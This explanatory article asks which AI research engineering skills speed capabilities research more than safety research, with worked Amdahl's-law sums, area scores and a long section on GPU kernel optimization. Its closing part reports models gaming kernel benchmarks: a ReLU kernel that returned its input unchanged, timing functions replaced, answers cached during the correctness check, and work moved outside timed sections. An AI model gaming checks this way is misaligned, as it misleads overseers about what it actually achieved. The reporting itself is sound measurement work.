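# Research engineering skills that speed AI capabilities more than safety research

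## What is AI research engineering, and why sort its skills by the research they help?

AI research engineering is the practical work of building, running, speeding up and debugging machine-learning experiments and training runs. The other, more visible half of AI research is deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how the company develops its Claude models, divides the work in roughly this way, with engineers who write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training, and researchers who choose the experiments, interpret the results and pick the next idea. The same person often does both.

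Until a few years ago, only people did this engineering. AI systems now do a large part of it at the companies that build them. Some engineering skills seem to help developers build stronger AI systems more than they help anyone make those systems safe. If so, a developer might want a model that is good at safety work but deliberately poor at those skills. Whether that makes sense depends on what the skills are used for.

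### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them.

AI models learn from web pages, books, computer code, and increasingly text that other models wrote. Engineers build a data pipeline, the software that collects this material, cleans it, filters out junk and duplicates, and mixes the different kinds in chosen proportions. Mistakes in the pipeline are easy to miss. If a filter wrongly removes every page that contains a table, engineers may not notice until months later, when the finished model is bad with tables.

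Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage from the data, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. This repeats across trillions of words. The arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. One chip would take far too long, so engineers split the job over thousands of them (distributed training). They write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU. They also choose the architecture (the layout of the calculation) and, before the run, the hyperparameters. These are settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

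Research engineers also have to keep their systems running. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, and it had a confirmed fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally take two to three days.

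A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, the later stages of training that shape its behaviour and skills. They train the model on examples of good answers, and then usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers build the practice environments and the graders. This work is fiddly because if a grader has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it.

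Evaluation means testing the trained model. Engineers write software that puts the model through thousands of tasks, such as maths problems or attempts to get help with a weapon, and scores every answer the same way. Serving means running the finished model for its users, which involves answering many requests at once, quickly and cheaply. Serving skills also matter inside the laboratory, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate enormous amounts of text.

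In practice, AI research constantly returns to earlier steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers designing an improvement, writing evaluations for it, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs and misbehaviour during training, and adding successful improvements to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others. OpenAI classifies this work using six phases from the research institute Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Research engineering covers most of "build" and "run", plus the part of "design" that consists of engineering specifications.

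### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. One example is making training code faster. Anthropic tests this skill on a small scale by giving each new Claude model some code that trains a small model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as speed-ups of real training. Still, an engineer who found even a modest saving in a real run could train the same model for less money, or a larger one for the same money.

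A second example is the choice of training data. A team trains several small models, each on a different mixture of code, mathematics and web text, then trains the large model on the mixture that gave the best scores.

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to measure and contain the harm if they do not. One open problem is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may eventually have to supervise systems more able than themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on this problem. The score was based on the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However,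 the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Other safety research leaves the model unchanged and works on the systems around it, for example by finding out what a monitor of AI agents fails to catch. Anthropic runs such a monitor, which checks its internal agents' actions before they take them. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

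Many projects are both capabilities and safety research. The standard technique of training a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers made models better behaved, and also made them far more useful products. Similarly, a method that lets a weak supervisor draw out everything a strong model can do would help with the supervision problem, but it would also help a developer who wants to train on problems too hard for people to grade. The definitions are based on a project's purpose, which can differ from its effects. Skills are even harder to classify because they have no purpose of their own, but one can try to estimate a skill's differential effect, which is how much more it speeds capabilities research than safety research.

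### Why order matters

The idea behind this sorting predates language models. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of differential technological development, which is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as well as the total amount of technology. A society is better off getting a protective technology before the dangerous one than after it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for governments, funders and companies, and thought it might be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI. They use low-emission technology as a model, since it has received preferential support because it can replace more harmful technology. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a much earlier attempt among the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge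 of defensive warfare to threatened cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Engineering skills are not obviously "technologies" in this sense, so applying the idea to them requires a broad definition that includes methods and techniques. Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in such a definition when they introduced their preprint.

### Why the question now concerns models

Sorting research engineering skills by the research they help has more practical use for AI models than for human engineers. A developer chooses a model's training data, its training tasks and the requests the finished system will accept, so the developer could conceivably make the model weak at particular skills on purpose. An employer can't switch off an engineer's ability to write GPU code. Models also now do enough of the engineering work for such a weakness to matter.

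By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of metrics that includes an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. Raj reports that, on this index, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

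Both numbers are self-reported and uncertain. The 80% counts lines of code, which Anthropic calls an imperfect measure because it captures quantity over quality. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes throwaway scripts and experimental code. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the leaders' claim. Anthropic derived the 26% from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

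Outsiders have little to check these figures against. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that several leading laboratories say AI generates most of their new code. It finds no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much ideas from AI contribute to better models. The share of code that AI writes is therefore not enough to work out how much it speeds up research. The evaluation group METR did make an estimate for Anthropic in November 2026. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that improvement was about twice as fast as in previous years on certain tasks.

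The automation is also very uneven, so it helps to describe a model by its skill profile, meaning how strong it is at each of many skills, rather than by one overall level. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Princeton, Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They gave AI agents six days to work on the central questions of unpublished conference papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the agents' work. The agents set up GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results without human help. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could not tell which hypothesis was worth a week of computing, or when an approach had failed.

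Anthropic's own data shows a partly similar pattern. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong move, the models' suggestions beat the human's choice only about 20% of the time. RAND also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

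Today's models are already better at engineering than at judgement. The proposal would also require them to be better at some engineering skills than at others. OpenAI raises the objection that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If every engineering skill helped both kinds of research equally, there would be nothing to sort. One reason to doubt that they do is that the two kinds of research use computing power differently. Raj reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The company explained that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing as frontier training. A skill that mainly gets more out of each chip may therefore help safety researchers less. However, the figure covers only one company in one week, and a small share of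 a very large computing budget can still be a lot of chips.

### Three claims that people run together

People discussing this topic tend to conflate three claims: that a skill has little use in safety research, that it speeds capabilities research, and that developers should keep a model weak at it. One can be true without the others. Knowledge of medieval law, for example, has little use in safety research but doesn't speed capabilities research either. Writing tidy, correct Python speeds capabilities research a great deal, but safety researchers also rely on it heavily.

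Even if a skill boosts capabilities and is nearly useless for safety, developers should not necessarily keep a model weak at it. Someone has to show that they can remove the skill without damaging related ones that safety researchers need, which is far from obvious because so many programming skills overlap. The limit could also affect other users, since weather forecasting and drug discovery use fast GPU code too. And the benefit of slowing capabilities research depends on what safety researchers would do with the extra time. These are practical questions because Anthropic already tried a limit of this general kind on a released model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.

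The weakness also has to actually slow capabilities research, and developers may work around it. OpenAI has published a small example. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, the company confined Astra to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The parallel is loose, because OpenAI restricted where the model could run and did not weaken its skills, but OpenAI itself concludes that computing power under new controls tends to be redirected to other uses.

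## How can one tell whether a skill helps capabilities research more than safety research?

To compare a skill's effect on capabilities and safety research, one needs to know what share of each uses the skill and how much faster that share goes when a model does it. Amdahl's law combines these into an overall speedup, which is limited by the parts of the work that stay slow. Anthropic applies the same logic to its own organisation, where speeding up one part of a process often moves the bottleneck to another. As Claude began to write more of the company's code, human code review became a new bottleneck.

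### Amdahl's law with two teams

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and work that needs a certain skill takes up a share f of it. A model then does that work s times faster. The rest of the project still takes 1 − f, and the skilled part now takes f/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a model makes one kind of engineering ten times faster (s = 10). A capabilities team that spends 30% of its time on that engineering would finish its project in 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, a speed-up of 1.37 times. A safety team that spends 5% of its time on it would finish in 0.95 + 0.005 = 0.955 of the old time, a speed-up of 1.05 times. Improving the model further would change little, because even if the engineering took no time at all, the speed-ups would only reach 1.43 and 1.05 times.

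The differential effect is the natural logarithm of the capabilities speed-up minus that of the safety speed-up, here 0.315 − 0.046, or about 0.27. Logarithms are used because speed-ups multiply, so going from normal speed to double speed should count the same as going from double to quadruple. The differential effect is zero if a skill helps both kinds of research equally and negative if it helps safety research more.

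A large differential effect doesn't make a skill a good one to remove. The table compares three invented skills, all with s = 10.

| Invented skill | Share of capabilities work | Share of safety work | Capabilities speed-up | Safety speed-up | Differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 30% | 5% | 1.37 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| General | 60% | 35% | 2.17 | 1.46 | 0.40 |
| Shared equally | 30% | 30% | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

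The general skill has the largest differential effect, but a safety team without it would lose a 1.46-times speed-up. The specialised skill is a better candidate to give up because losing it would hardly slow safety researchers. Comparing skills therefore requires knowing the safety speed-up as well as the differential effect.

These sums start from a team without AI and add one skill, whereas a developer who deliberately weakens a model removes one skill from a model that is fast at everything else. Suppose the model does all the work of both teams ten times faster, so that each project takes 0.1 of its original time. If the model loses the specialised skill, people have to do that part at the old speed. The capabilities project then takes 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its original time, which is 3.7 times as long as with the full model. The safety project takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145, or 1.45 times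 as long.

The differential effect is now about 0.94, far larger than before. But the safety team also loses much more than its original 5% would suggest, because the one slow part now takes up about a third of its time. As models automate more of the other work, a small gap in their skills slows everyone down more.

### How researchers spend their time

Real values of f are scarce. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report published by Epoch AI, comes closest to providing them. It draws on hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work, and separates tasks that people often group together as "coding". Prototype engineering means writing the first working version of an experiment. Performance engineering means reworking an existing system to improve something measurable, such as its speed or memory use. Debugging, organising distributed training and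 monitoring training runs are also separate tasks.

All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One estimated that a model that could implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another said the same work takes "hours or days in a multi-month project". A third thought debugging might take up 70% of coding time, if that includes everything after the first failure.

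These answers differ too much to use as they stand. Three days in a three-month project is roughly 5%. With s = 10, a 60% share gives a speed-up of 2.17 times and a 5% share gives 1.05 times. This gap between two individuals in the same study is wider than the gap between the two teams in the first example. Owen calls the estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests measuring time use directly, for instance by recording researchers' screens.

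The interviews also don't provide separate shares for safety research. Owen looked for people who had improved architectures or algorithms, devised post-training enhancements, or helped develop large models. The eight interviewees' expertise included interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), but the report gives no breakdown by kind of research. The interviews date from 2024, before AI agents took over much of the coding at some companies. Someone who spent most of their day debugging then may now spend it checking an agent's fixes.

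Epoch AI's newer *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a much finer list of tasks but doesn't give the share of time spent on each. O*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. It is too coarse for this purpose. For example, one of its tasks for computer researchers is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies, such as keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). A high rating shows that a model can do a task, which bears on s, but f could still have almost any value. Epoch AI suggests building on the list by surveying researchers about the help they get on each task, or by sorting a company's internal AI usage logs into the same categories.

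Staff surveys mostly measure overall productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research by METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The company's essay gives one median for all the research teams, which, even if accurate, wouldn't show whether safety researchers gained more or less than their colleagues, or from which skills.

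Such answers may also be unreliable in general. METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic survey, about model use, that the company cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it is difficult to get calibrated responses to surveys like this one. If people struggle to judge their overall speed-up, they will probably do worse at dividing it among a dozen overlapping skills.

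Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear whether productivity improvements differ between safety teams and other teams, and they recommend that companies start tracking this. They consider staff surveys and tests of AI research skills the easiest ways to begin. They also propose recording how researchers allocate their time, with third parties building the tracking software. These records would help with f if the categories were fine enough to separate writing a kernel from fixing a typo.

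### What working hours leave out

Even a perfect timesheet would leave out some of a skill's value. Suppose an engineer spends two weeks on a kernel that cuts the computing needed for every later experiment by a fifth. The timesheet records only the two weeks, but the team can run 25% more experiments on the same chips for as long as it uses the kernel. Performance skills often work like this, so applying Amdahl's law to working hours will understate their value.

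How much a skill speeds up research depends on whether a team is short of people or short of chips. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster, had replaced each employee, giving 900 times as much thinking in total. The report's first takeaway was that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of it. In that scenario, most labour-saving skills would lose much of their value, and skills that get more out of each chip would become more valuable. Working out the trade-off requires a production function, a formula that relates output to labour and computing power. The same formula matters later, in estimating how much time a limit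 would gain.

Computing budgets offer some evidence of which research is short of chips, but they are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's sample week, safety work received 6% of research computing, or about 12% when the company counted only AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company calls both figures conservative. A small share may also mean that safety researchers get fewer chips than they need, in which case a skill that gets more work out of each chip would be very useful to them.

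Timesheets also miss work that a team gets from others. A safety researcher may use fast kernels all day without writing one, because the kernels come with an open-source library or another team in the company maintains them. The researcher's f for kernel writing is zero, but the research depends on somebody having the skill. Making a model worse at kernel writing would do little immediate harm to the safety project, as long as others kept supplying the kernels. If the library's maintainers relied on the same model, the harm would come later and would not show up in the safety team's hours.

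In Owen's interviews, participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, but those who worked directly on large-scale experiments described it as a significant challenge. One carefully tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet. A skill's share may therefore depend as much on the size of the experiment as on whether its purpose is safety.

A skill that takes up little of a project's time can still be indispensable. Amdahl's law assumes that, without the model, someone would still do the work at the old speed, but sometimes nobody on the team can. One of Owen's participants described reverse-engineering the hardware design of AI chips to write faster GPU code, which few researchers could do if asked. If a safety project needs this once, for three days, the skill covers a tiny share of the planned hours, but the project can't be completed without it. Six of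 the eight participants also stressed how much depends on planning and choosing hypotheses, though their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time.

A usable test would start with f and s for each kind of research, then cover the skill's effect on computing costs, whether a team could get the work done elsewhere, and whether any important project would stop without it. Most of those inputs are still guesses.

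### Scoring whole areas of research

In January 2026, Jan Wehner scored areas of research, instead of skills, to forecast where AI would first speed up progress tenfold. Wehner picked five safety areas and five capabilities areas and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means the area is easier to speed up.

Feedback quality (how easily one can tell whether the work succeeded) and "compute vs labour" (how much extra labour helps, as opposed to extra chips) had the highest weights, at 2.5 each. Reliance on routine engineering over new insight had a weight of 1.5, and task length 1.0. The remaining factors had low weights: companies' economic incentive to automate (0.5), the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage the research (0.4), and the availability of training data (0.2).

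Wehner skimmed papers and read AI-generated reports on daily work in each area, then gave a personal rating. Wehner also used Google Scholar paper counts to inform the data ratings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated ten papers per area for insight. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated every area on every factor. The final numbers are weighted averages, with Wehner's judgement counting five-thirds as much as the three chatbots' combined. The exercise took about a week, and Wehner asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

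The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Training efficiency, the area closest to fast GPU code and distributed training, scored 7.09. One can check this by multiplying each rating by its weight:

(1.0 × 6.12) + (1.5 × 6.23) + (0.2 × 7.00) + (2.5 × 9.12) + (2.5 × 5.25) + (0.4 × 9.00) + (0.5 × 9.12) = 60.95

The terms are, in order, task length, engineering, data, feedback, compute vs labour, sabotage risk and incentive. The weights add up to 8.6, and 60.95 / 8.6 = 7.09.

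Pretraining improvements scored only 5.37, lower than three of the safety areas, because they were rated 2.12 on compute vs labour. Progress in pretraining depends on expensive runs, so Wehner expects extra labour to help little. That is reasonable for labour in general but fits engineering skills badly, because a skill that gets more out of each chip is most useful where chips are scarce. Wehner notes that extra labour might find efficiency gains or design better experiments, but the low rating still lowers pretraining's score.

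Setting the weight on compute vs labour to zero removes that penalty. The other weights add up to 6.1, so pretraining's score rises to 40.89 / 6.1 = 6.70. The score for AI control, research on containing AI systems that may be working against their developers, falls from 5.78 to 29.40 / 6.1 = 4.82, and the two areas swap places. The table gives the same calculation for every area, and a second one that sets the weight on feedback quality to zero instead.

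| Area | Wehner's score | Without compute vs labour | Without feedback quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.57 | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.60 | 5.13 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising more capable AI) | 4.76 | 3.94 | 5.12 |
| AI control | 5.78 | 4.82 | 6.35 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 5.93 | 5.23 | 6.87 |
| **Safety average** | 5.21 | 4.03 | 5.94 |
| Pretraining improvements | 5.37 | 6.70 | 4.50 |
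| Post-training improvements | 6.21 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Data generation and curation | 6.22 | 7.18 | 6.31 |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools) | 7.35 | 7.65 | 7.29 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 | 7.84 | 6.25 |
| **Capabilities average** | 6.45 | 7.27 | 6.02 |

If compute vs labour is left out of the scoring, every capabilities area scores above every safety area, and training efficiency moves into first place. If feedback quality is left out, the capabilities and safety averages are almost equal. The overall result therefore depends heavily on the judgement that success is easier to recognise in capabilities work than in safety work. This is plausible, because researchers can measure whether a training script runs faster, whereas a model that seems to behave well may be hiding its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues give much the same reason for thinking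 that safety research may be harder to accelerate. Still, the size of the gap comes from ratings by one person and three chatbots, and from a weight that Wehner chose.

The scores estimate how easily AI could speed up an area as a whole, so they also don't measure how much safety researchers use a given skill. Interpretability would get the same 5.53 whether its researchers wrote GPU kernels every day or never. The closest thing to a measure of skill use is the engineering factor, which averages 7.09 for the capabilities areas and 4.94 for the safety areas. But the areas overlap on this factor, with dangerous capability evaluations rated 7.56, above both pretraining (6.12) and training efficiency (6.23). The factor also doesn't distinguish between kinds of engineering, so a team that builds test environments and a team that tunes GPU code could get the same rating.

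An experiment could test this more directly. Chan and colleagues list randomised trials comparing humans and AI as one way to track progress in safety and capabilities research separately, though they warn that trials take much more effort than surveys. To isolate a skill, one could give safety and capabilities researchers real projects and randomly assign each project a model with or without the skill. Comparing the finished work, the time taken and the computing used would show whether the skill saves compute as well as time. Researchers would also need access to their usual libraries and help from their usual colleagues, or the trial would exaggerate how much they lose without the skill.

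## What does GPU kernel optimization contribute, and who uses it?

GPU kernel optimization means rewriting kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs, so that they produce the same answer in less time. Language models spend most of their computing time in these programs, in both training and use, so faster kernels lower the cost of both. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

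### How a GPU runs a kernel

A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, but they can only work on numbers stored close to them. The main memory is large (192 gigabytes on Nvidia's B200 chip) and comparatively slow. Much smaller and faster memories sit beside the arithmetic units. A kernel copies numbers from main memory into fast memory, calculates with them, and writes the results back. The GPU runs many copies of the kernel at once, each on a different part of the data.

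A GPU does arithmetic on ordinary cores, which process one number at a time, and on tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at a much higher rate. A kernel that doesn't use the tensor cores for matrix multiplication leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

### The roofline rule

A good kernel does its arithmetic and moves its data at the same time, so its running time can't be shorter than the slower of the two:

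time ≥ max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published the roofline model in 2009. *SOL-ExecBench*, a 2026 paper by Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia, uses it to calculate the fastest a kernel could run on a given chip.

An illustrative chip can do 1,000 trillion operations and move 3.3 trillion bytes per second, or about 300 operations for every byte. A kernel that does fewer operations per byte than this will leave the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data.

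Multiplying two large matrices easily passes this test. Suppose each matrix has n rows and n columns, with n = 8,192, and each number takes two bytes. Each entry of the result needs n multiplications and n additions, which makes 2n³ operations in total, or 1.1 trillion. The chip does these in 1.1 milliseconds. Reading two matrices and writing one moves 6n² bytes, or about 400 million, which takes only 0.12 milliseconds. The kernel does n/3 operations per byte, or about 2,700, so arithmetic limits its speed.

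By contrast, ReLU, a common step in neural networks, works element by element, replacing every negative number with zero. For each number, it does one operation but reads two bytes and writes two bytes, which is a quarter of an operation per byte. On the same matrix, moving the data takes 0.08 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes less than a thousandth of that, so faster arithmetic units would not speed up this kernel.

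### Fusion, tiling and FlashAttention

When data movement is the bottleneck, engineers try to reduce it, for example through fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose a model scales the matrix, adds a constant and applies ReLU. Three separate kernels read and write the whole matrix three times, which takes 0.24 milliseconds. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations and writes the result, which takes 0.08 milliseconds. An engineer can save more time by adding the three operations to the end of the matrix multiplication kernel, so that they run while its results are still in fast memory. The multiplication and the three operations then take about 1.1 milliseconds in total, instead of 1.34 with separate kernels.

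Fusion doesn't help much when arithmetic is the bottleneck, because the data movement was already hidden behind it.

Tiling means working on small blocks of a matrix. The figure of 2,700 operations per byte holds only if the kernel reads each number from main memory once. A naive kernel that fetches a full row and a full column for every entry of the result does only half an operation per byte. A kernel that loads a block of t × t numbers from each matrix and does all the multiplications it can with them does t/2 operations per byte. Blocks of about 600 × 600 would keep the illustrative chip busy. The fastest memory is usually too small for that, so real kernels use smaller tiles within larger ones, sized to fit the chip's different levels of memory.

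The best-known example of both techniques is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao, Daniel Fu and colleagues published in 2022. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the others in a passage. For each token, the model computes a score s for every token in the passage, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average a set of vectors v:

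output = Σ eˢ·v ÷ Σ eˢ

An input of 8,192 tokens produces 67 million scores, and a model computes that many scores many times in every layer. Standard code writes all the scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to compute the average. The denominator of each weight depends on every score in the row, which seems to rule out tiling.

FlashAttention gets around this with running totals. It keeps the largest score so far (m), the bottom of the fraction so far (ℓ) and the top so far (o). When a new tile raises the largest score to m′, the kernel rescales the old totals and adds the new terms:

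ℓ′ = ℓ·e^(m − m′) + Σ e^(s − m′)

o′ = o·e^(m − m′) + Σ e^(s − m′)·v

After the last tile, o ÷ ℓ is the same answer as before, apart from rounding. The full table of scores never has to go to main memory. Training uses the scores a second time, and FlashAttention recalculates them. It does more arithmetic than the standard method but still finishes sooner. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts its speed at two to four times that of standard attention, with memory use that grows in proportion to the length of the passage instead of its square.

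Very few people could have written FlashAttention, but anyone can import it.

### What AI systems have achieved

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) became the standard test. It has 250 tasks, each with a working program in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library. The model has to write a faster version with the same output. The tasks range from single operations to whole neural networks.

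METR revised the test that same month. It removed 45 faulty tasks, left out the hardest original level, and added 14 tasks based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. It also built an agent that works on eight attempts in parallel, builds on the promising ones, and makes up to 300 attempts per problem. The best kernels from the original KernelBench agents averaged a speed-up of 1.05 times. With METR's agent, the same generation of models reached 1.81 times, and taking the best kernel from any model raised this to 2.01. The project took about four engineer-weeks, so the models already had much of this skill before METR built its agent.

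METR warned against concluding from these results that agents have automated kernel engineering. The starting programs were simple, everything ran on one GPU, and the tasks involved only running models, not training them. The agents also failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. METR guessed that a leading company spends around five engineer-years optimizing how it serves each new model architecture, which is about 100,000 times the resources its agents used.

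Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, started from much better code. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. Google used it to choose the tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. Its choices made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' own rules had, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made one FlashAttention implementation up to 32.5% faster. These speedups are smaller than METR's, but they are better evidence of a contribution to frontier AI because they improve on code that experts had already tuned for production.

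Anthropic's training-code task tests more than kernel writing because it covers all the code that trains a small model. The speed-up on this task rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, gives intermediate results of 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Opus 4.6.

The closest comparison with human experts is *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), which uses 26 kernel tasks from widely used software, including FlashAttention and the serving systems vLLM and SGLang. Each model had 350 turns to write, test and time its code on a B200. The score of 1.00 is the speed of the first correct kernels that Claude Fable 5 wrote.

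| Kernels | Score | Times as fast as PyTorch | Share of expert speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch reference | 0.056 | 1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 23 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 25 | 59% |
| Human experts | 2.33 | 42 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 48 | 115% |

Of the five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without help. The comparison may slightly overstate its ability, because the experts' kernels come from general-purpose libraries, while the agents knew which input sizes the test would use. The expert code is also public, so models may have seen it in training.

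Li and colleagues then gave the models written explanations of the experts' designs, without the code. Opus 4.8 rose to 2.31, almost level with the experts, and Astra to 3.33. One of these designs concerns Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The obvious program rewrites a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix at every step, while the experts' version does most of the steps on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Finding that trick takes mathematics as much as programming, so a developer who wanted a model to be bad at kernels would have to decide how much of the mathematics to treat as part of that skill.

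### Why models learn this skill quickly, and why reported speed-ups can mislead

Reinforcement learning works best when a machine can grade each attempt, and GPU kernels are close to ideal for this. The grader compiles each kernel, compares its output with the reference program's, and times it. The score improves with every microsecond saved, so even a small improvement gives the model a useful signal. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, list several systems built this way, including CUDA-L1 and CUDA Agent.

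Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model much better at kernel optimization. METR trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of its agents' best solutions to the easier tasks, then tested it on the 14 new tasks. The training closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a stronger model, although METR cautions that the sample was small. If the result holds up, someone able to fine-tune a weakened model could restore much of the skill with fairly little training.

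But the grader has to time programs reliably, and for very short programs the timing is mostly noise and overhead. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the test's creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, therefore made the problems much bigger. Its ReLU task now takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013, which gives a cleaner signal to systems that learn from running times.

Models also find ways to score well without writing a faster kernel. The original KernelBench drew its test inputs from numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same shape as the test inputs. The kernel passed because ReLU does not change positive numbers, and it registered a 374-fold speed-up.

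Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for such tricks. Some agents ran work on background threads that the timer didn't track. Others saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs, or replaced the timing function itself. In Anthropic's training-code task, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function outside the timed section. Anthropic excluded trials like this from the scores and had people check the best results. In a separate optimization job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement.

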